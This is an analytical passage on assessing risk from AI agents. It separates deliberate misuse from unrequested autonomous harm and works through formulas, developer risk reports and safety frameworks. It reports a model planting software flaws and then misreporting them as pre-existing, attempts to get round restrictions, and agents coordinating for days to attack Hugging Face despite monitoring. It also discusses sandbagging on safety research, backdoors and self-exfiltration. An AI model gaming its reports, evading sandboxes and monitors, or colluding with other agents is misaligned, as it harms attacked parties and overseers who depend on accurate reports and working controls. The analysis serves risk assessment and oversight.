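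According to the system card, early versions of the model also occasionally planted a flaw in software Anthropic had asked them to examine for vulnerabilities, then reported it as if it had already been there. This would inflate a count that nobody checked against the original software, but it can't explain the thousands of findings. Anthropic saw clearly dishonest behaviour of any kind in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, saw planted flaws only in sandboxed copies, and found no clear case in the final version.

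Staff can also overestimate how much a system did by itself. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major piece of research. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Outsiders who heard only the initial claims would credit the model with too much autonomy.

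Bayes' rule applies to a developer's boasts as well as to its silence. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer would announce a remarkable ability in 90% of cases where the model has it and in 50% of cases where the model falls well short. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, the announcement raises that to only 64%. If outside testers must confirm the claim first, and they would wrongly confirm it in 10% of cases where the model falls well short, the probability rises to 90%.

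A company can exaggerate what its model is able to do and still miss what the model does unasked, so doubts about the vulnerability counts are no reason to dismiss the incident reports. The company also gains much less from admitting that its own safety review missed the worst behaviour than from advertising that its model found thousands of flaws, so the admission is more credible than the count.

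### What a description has to contain

Before silence about unrequested actions can count for much, a description needs to state:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and whether training continued afterwards
- the tools, permissions, network access and scaffold, and which safeguards were on
- how many separate runs there were, how long they lasted, and how many gave the model a reason to break a rule
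- what counted as an unrequested action, who or what looked for it, and how many known examples that method catches
- the last date the description covers, and what kinds of incident the developer has left out or is still investigating

Anthropic gives several of its rates for Mythos Preview as a share of completions, which are single outputs of the model. A manager deciding whether to leave the system running overnight needs the rate per job, which can be much higher because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a job takes 200 completions, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 2% of jobs would include one.

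With this information, a reader can estimate an upper limit on how often the model acts autonomously, which the statement "We observed no autonomous action" doesn't allow on its own. Suppose a company reports 5,000 independent runs of the released model, on tasks that often had no permitted solution, with the same tools its customers use. Its monitor, which catches 90% of known examples, flagged nothing. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Allowing for what the monitor misses, the 5,000 runs count as 4,500, so the rate in those conditions is probably below one in 1,500. An outside body with access to the records could check each of these figures.

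## How should agency enter a risk assessment?

The harm from a model acting unasked depends on how often it does so, how many runs there are, and what the system can reach during them. A risk assessor therefore needs more than an estimate of frequency, such as fewer than one run in 1,500. That estimate is irrelevant if a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm.

It helps to separate directed harm from unrequested harm. In directed harm, a person tells the system to do something harmful, or uses its output to do it, so the system needs no initiative. In unrequested harm, the system does something harmful that its user or operator did not ask for. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* covers both. It warns that AI can help malicious actors steal credentials and exploit vulnerabilities, and it discusses the attack on Hugging Face by agents that nobody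 had told to target it.

### A calculation for each route

As a first approximation, the number of harmful events on each route is a product of several factors:

```
directed harm    = willing attackers
                   × share of them with access
                   × attempts by each
                   × share of attempts that safeguards miss
                   × chance that an attempt succeeds

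unrequested harm = runs
                   × chance of an unrequested action in a run
                   × share of those actions that can do real damage
                   × share that safeguards miss
```

A model's capability mainly affects the chance of success in the first product. Its propensity is the chance of an unrequested action in the second product, and its affordances largely determine how many unrequested actions can do damage.

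The numbers here are invented. Suppose 2,000 people want to use a model to break into companies, and 5% of them get access to it. These 100 people make ten attempts each per year, or 1,000 in total. Safeguards block 90% of the attempts, and a fifth of the remaining 100 succeed, so there are 20 break-ins a year.

Suppose people run the same model a million times a day. It does something unrequested in one run in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases it has enough access to do serious damage. That makes 100 unrequested actions a day that could do serious damage, or one per 10,000 runs. If safeguards stop 99% of them, one still gets through each day, or 365 a year. The developer could truthfully say that 99.99% of runs contain no such action and that its safeguards stop 99% of the rest.

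If someone then proved that the model never acts unasked, the 365 would fall to zero. The 20 break-ins would remain, because the first product doesn't depend on the model's initiative. Similarly, Epoch AI says that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos would force defenders to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast assumes only that there are people who want to attack, not that the model acts on its own initiative.

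Anthropic reduced the share of willing attackers with access to Mythos Preview by restricting it to selected organisations, but this did nothing about the incidents inside the company, where the users were its own staff.

Autonomy, unlike initiative, affects both the risk that people will use an AI system for attacks and the risk that it will take harmful actions nobody requested. If a system can carry out a whole attack, one person can make more attempts, and people without the skill to attack by themselves can do so too. People also leave such a system running unattended, so they are less likely to catch an unrequested action in time. Showing that AI systems lack autonomy would therefore support lower estimates of both risks.

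The formula for unrequested harm also explains how a better-behaved model can be riskier. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but rated its risk higher than that of earlier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Suppose a new model acts unasked half as often as the old one, but staff run it three times as much and twice as large a share of its unrequested actions can do damage. Unrequested harm then triples. The institute objects that clients choose to follow a guide, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane. That is a fair point about who bears the risk, but it doesn't affect the calculation of how much harm occurs.

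### When multiplying misleads

These products give averages, which are little help in predicting the worst day. If the million daily runs are independent and one harmful action a day gets through on average, a day with more than five should come less than once in four years. If instead the model does nothing harmful for almost two years and then 700 agents join the same attack on one day, the average is still about one a day, but a security team that can handle five incidents at once would be overwhelmed. The second pattern is closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

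Coordination can also defeat the safeguards. In the example, they stop 99 of the 100 dangerous actions each day. If the agent that gets through can tell the others how, all 100 may get through. Adding another safeguard may help less than it seems. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99% if they fail for unrelated reasons, but only 90% if the same trick defeats both.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and says the Hugging Face attack showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. The company now has its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, or contact agents it has tried to isolate them from. This is a sensible test, because isolation between agents is what would make their failures independent.

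In April, Anthropic argued that large-scale coordination between copies of Mythos Preview would probably be discovered, because the copies could communicate mainly through text that software or employees monitored. Anthropic reasoned that if a complicated plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. Three months later, OpenAI's agents exchanged plans for five days before the company learned that they had attacked Hugging Face.

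The attack shows that Anthropic's argument depends heavily on complete monitoring and on someone acting on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. In May, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board but left the runs going. The attack does not refute Anthropic's argument, which covered only systems with safeguards like Anthropic's own.

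OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack lasting several days, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a database. Anthropic likewise says that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions. An assessor should therefore make separate estimates of the share of reversible and irreversible actions that safeguards miss.

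Multiplying fixed rates sometimes overstates the risk. For example, Anthropic is concerned that a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, such as writing faulty code. Each instance would be easy for the model and hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. But to do much damage, the model would have to do this very often, and researchers would then be more likely to notice. A calculation with fixed rates can combine frequent sabotage with a low rate of detection, even though the two are unlikely to occur together.

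Directed attacks aren't independent either, since attackers share methods and one attacker's way around a model's refusals can help others. The two routes can also combine. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that unauthorised users might gain access to Mythos and cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident. For example, a criminal might direct an agent at one company, and the agent might go on to attack that company's suppliers. An assessor who counted unrequested harm only from the developer's own runs would miss this case.

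### Which thresholds require autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level of capability in each of three areas.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Must it work without human intervention? |
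|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | No |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process for a biological threat with tools | Only under the second option |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, "including by automating" whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Largely |
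| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Yes |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them | No |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | Yes |

None of the six thresholds requires a model to do anything it wasn't asked to do or to have goals of its own. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it said the model could find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step.

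*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online commentary, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires automation, although AI might "massively boost humans" before it reaches that point. The word "including" in the threshold lets OpenAI count other ways of removing a bottleneck, but the threshold mentions only automation. The criticism has force because a model that makes a skilled attacker five times as productive could do as much damage as one that runs five attacks for him. The biology threshold avoids this problem because it is based on how much help a person gets.

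According to the same commentary, misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company serves from its own computers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable if the warning comes early enough, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

#### Where initiative enters

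When OpenAI chooses safeguards, it separately considers severe harm that a malicious user causes with the model and severe harm that a misaligned model causes autonomously, without being asked. One argument it accepts for the safety of a possibly misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks by itself, which OpenAI calls "Lack of Autonomous Capability".

The argument from lack of autonomy is a formal version of the doubt about agency. OpenAI does not use it in its arguments about malicious users, which rely on refusals that users cannot get around, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and giving access only to people it trusts. OpenAI could hardly use it about Astra's hacking either, since a model has to work without human intervention to reach the Critical level.

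Of the three High thresholds, only the cybersecurity threshold calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was concerned that a model able to hack and work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitors that the company uses to control every other risk. Something close to this happened in July during a test, and "deployment" does not clearly include testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

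### Anthropic's risk report and the EU code

Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview covers only unrequested harm. Its threat model is an AI that uses powerful affordances inside an organisation to "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse but includes harm that the AI causes as a side effect, so the threat model does not require the AI to have goals of its own.

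Like the formula for unrequested harm, Anthropic's assessment separates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action from how likely the attempt is to succeed. It covers six pathways, including the model inserting backdoors into code, corrupting the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic rates the strength of each reason for reassurance in words, not numbers.

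Anthropic rates Mythos Preview's likely lack of propensity as a "moderate" reassurance for five of the six pathways and a "weak" one for the sixth, in which an unauthorised copy of the model keeps running inside the company. It rates no consideration higher than moderate on any pathway. It also says it cannot rule out any pathway by relying on limited affordances alone, because staff use the model so widely. The company does not believe that the model has dangerous coherent goals, but it did not think this belief was enough to support its assessment.

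Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk is "very low" therefore does not cover what a criminal could do with the model. Quoting it as the total risk would leave out the misuse that led the company to restrict access.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. The division is useful because a reassuring result about one does not show that the others are safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, lists cybersecurity and loss of control as separate risk categories. Proof that a model never acts unasked would greatly reduce concern about loss of control, but most of the risk from people using it for cyberattacks would remain.

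### Does risk rise with autonomy?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people cede to an AI system, the more risks arise. They note that philosophers usually explain agency in terms of mental states, which AI systems are not known to have, and take this to suggest that the systems lack genuine agency. They still consider the systems increasingly dangerous, so they base their argument on autonomy rather than agency.

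Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of control. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They reviewed AI products, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and identified 14 values that agents can affect, such as privacy, safety and accuracy. They then considered how greater autonomy would change the benefits and risks for each value.

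They argue that steps that seem safe individually could combine to cause harm, and that an early mistake can lead to others. They also cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. Human checks are most valuable in cases like this, where acting on an error would be catastrophic and irreversible.

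However, Mitchell and colleagues did not count how often systems at each level caused harm, and they identify risks at every level. For seven of the 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, some of the risk comes from the underlying model and is present even in the simplest system.

Ranking different systems by autonomy does not rank them by risk, because a chat model can also enable serious harm. A model that could teach a novice to make a known biological weapon would meet OpenAI's High threshold, yet it would be at the bottom of the autonomy scale because the novice would do all the work. The weapon could kill far more people than an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files.

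The argument is much stronger when applied to two set-ups of the same model, with the same users and tasks. Once a chat model is connected to tools, its harmful advice is still as dangerous as before, and it may also act on its own mistakes. Autonomy can also prevent some harm, since an agent that tests its code may catch an error a person would miss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge such benefits but find no clear benefit in giving up human control entirely.

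The damage a system could do depends on what it can access as well as its level of autonomy. Mythos Preview wrote and ran its own code in Anthropic's container, which would put it at the top of the scale even though the container was meant to keep it away from other computers. A system that could only choose the amount and recipient of a bank transfer would rank lower but might do more damage. Mitchell and colleagues partly account for this by also defining full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which fits the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests better than a coding agent that stays within its permissions.

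### What a lack of agency would justify

AISI's results on Zero Energy show that AI systems already have autonomy in some attacks. If they lacked it, developers could worry less about unattended runs, and governments could lower their forecasts of large-scale automated attacks. Both would still need to control dangerous help with biology, where a person can do the work.

If a system had autonomy but never took unrequested actions, its developer could relax some of the measures that protect against the system itself. The developer might not need to isolate agents from one another so strictly, or check each tool request for signs of misconduct. The savings could be considerable, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

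The developer would still need refusals, checks on customers, and protection against theft of the model, and software makers would still need to fix their flaws quickly. Some of the monitoring would also be worth keeping. Mitchell and colleagues discuss hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to steal its user's confidential information. The user did not request the theft, but it requires no initiative from the agent, because the outsider directed it. A perfectly obedient agent could also delete the wrong database by mistake.

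If a system had no goals of its own, an assessor could worry less that it was behaving well in tests while waiting for a better opportunity. Good test results would then be more informative, but the system could still cause harm nobody asked for while trying only to finish its assigned task. For example, Anthropic thinks it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would get around a security restriction to finish a task and leave a permanent vulnerability behind.

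How much an assessor should relax also depends on how certain she is. Suppose she is 90% sure that the system in the worked example never acts unasked, but thinks it would cause 365 harmful events a year if it did. She should still expect about 37 a year on average. To bring that below one without any other safeguard, she would have to be more than 99.7% sure, and a developer's silence could not justify that much confidence.
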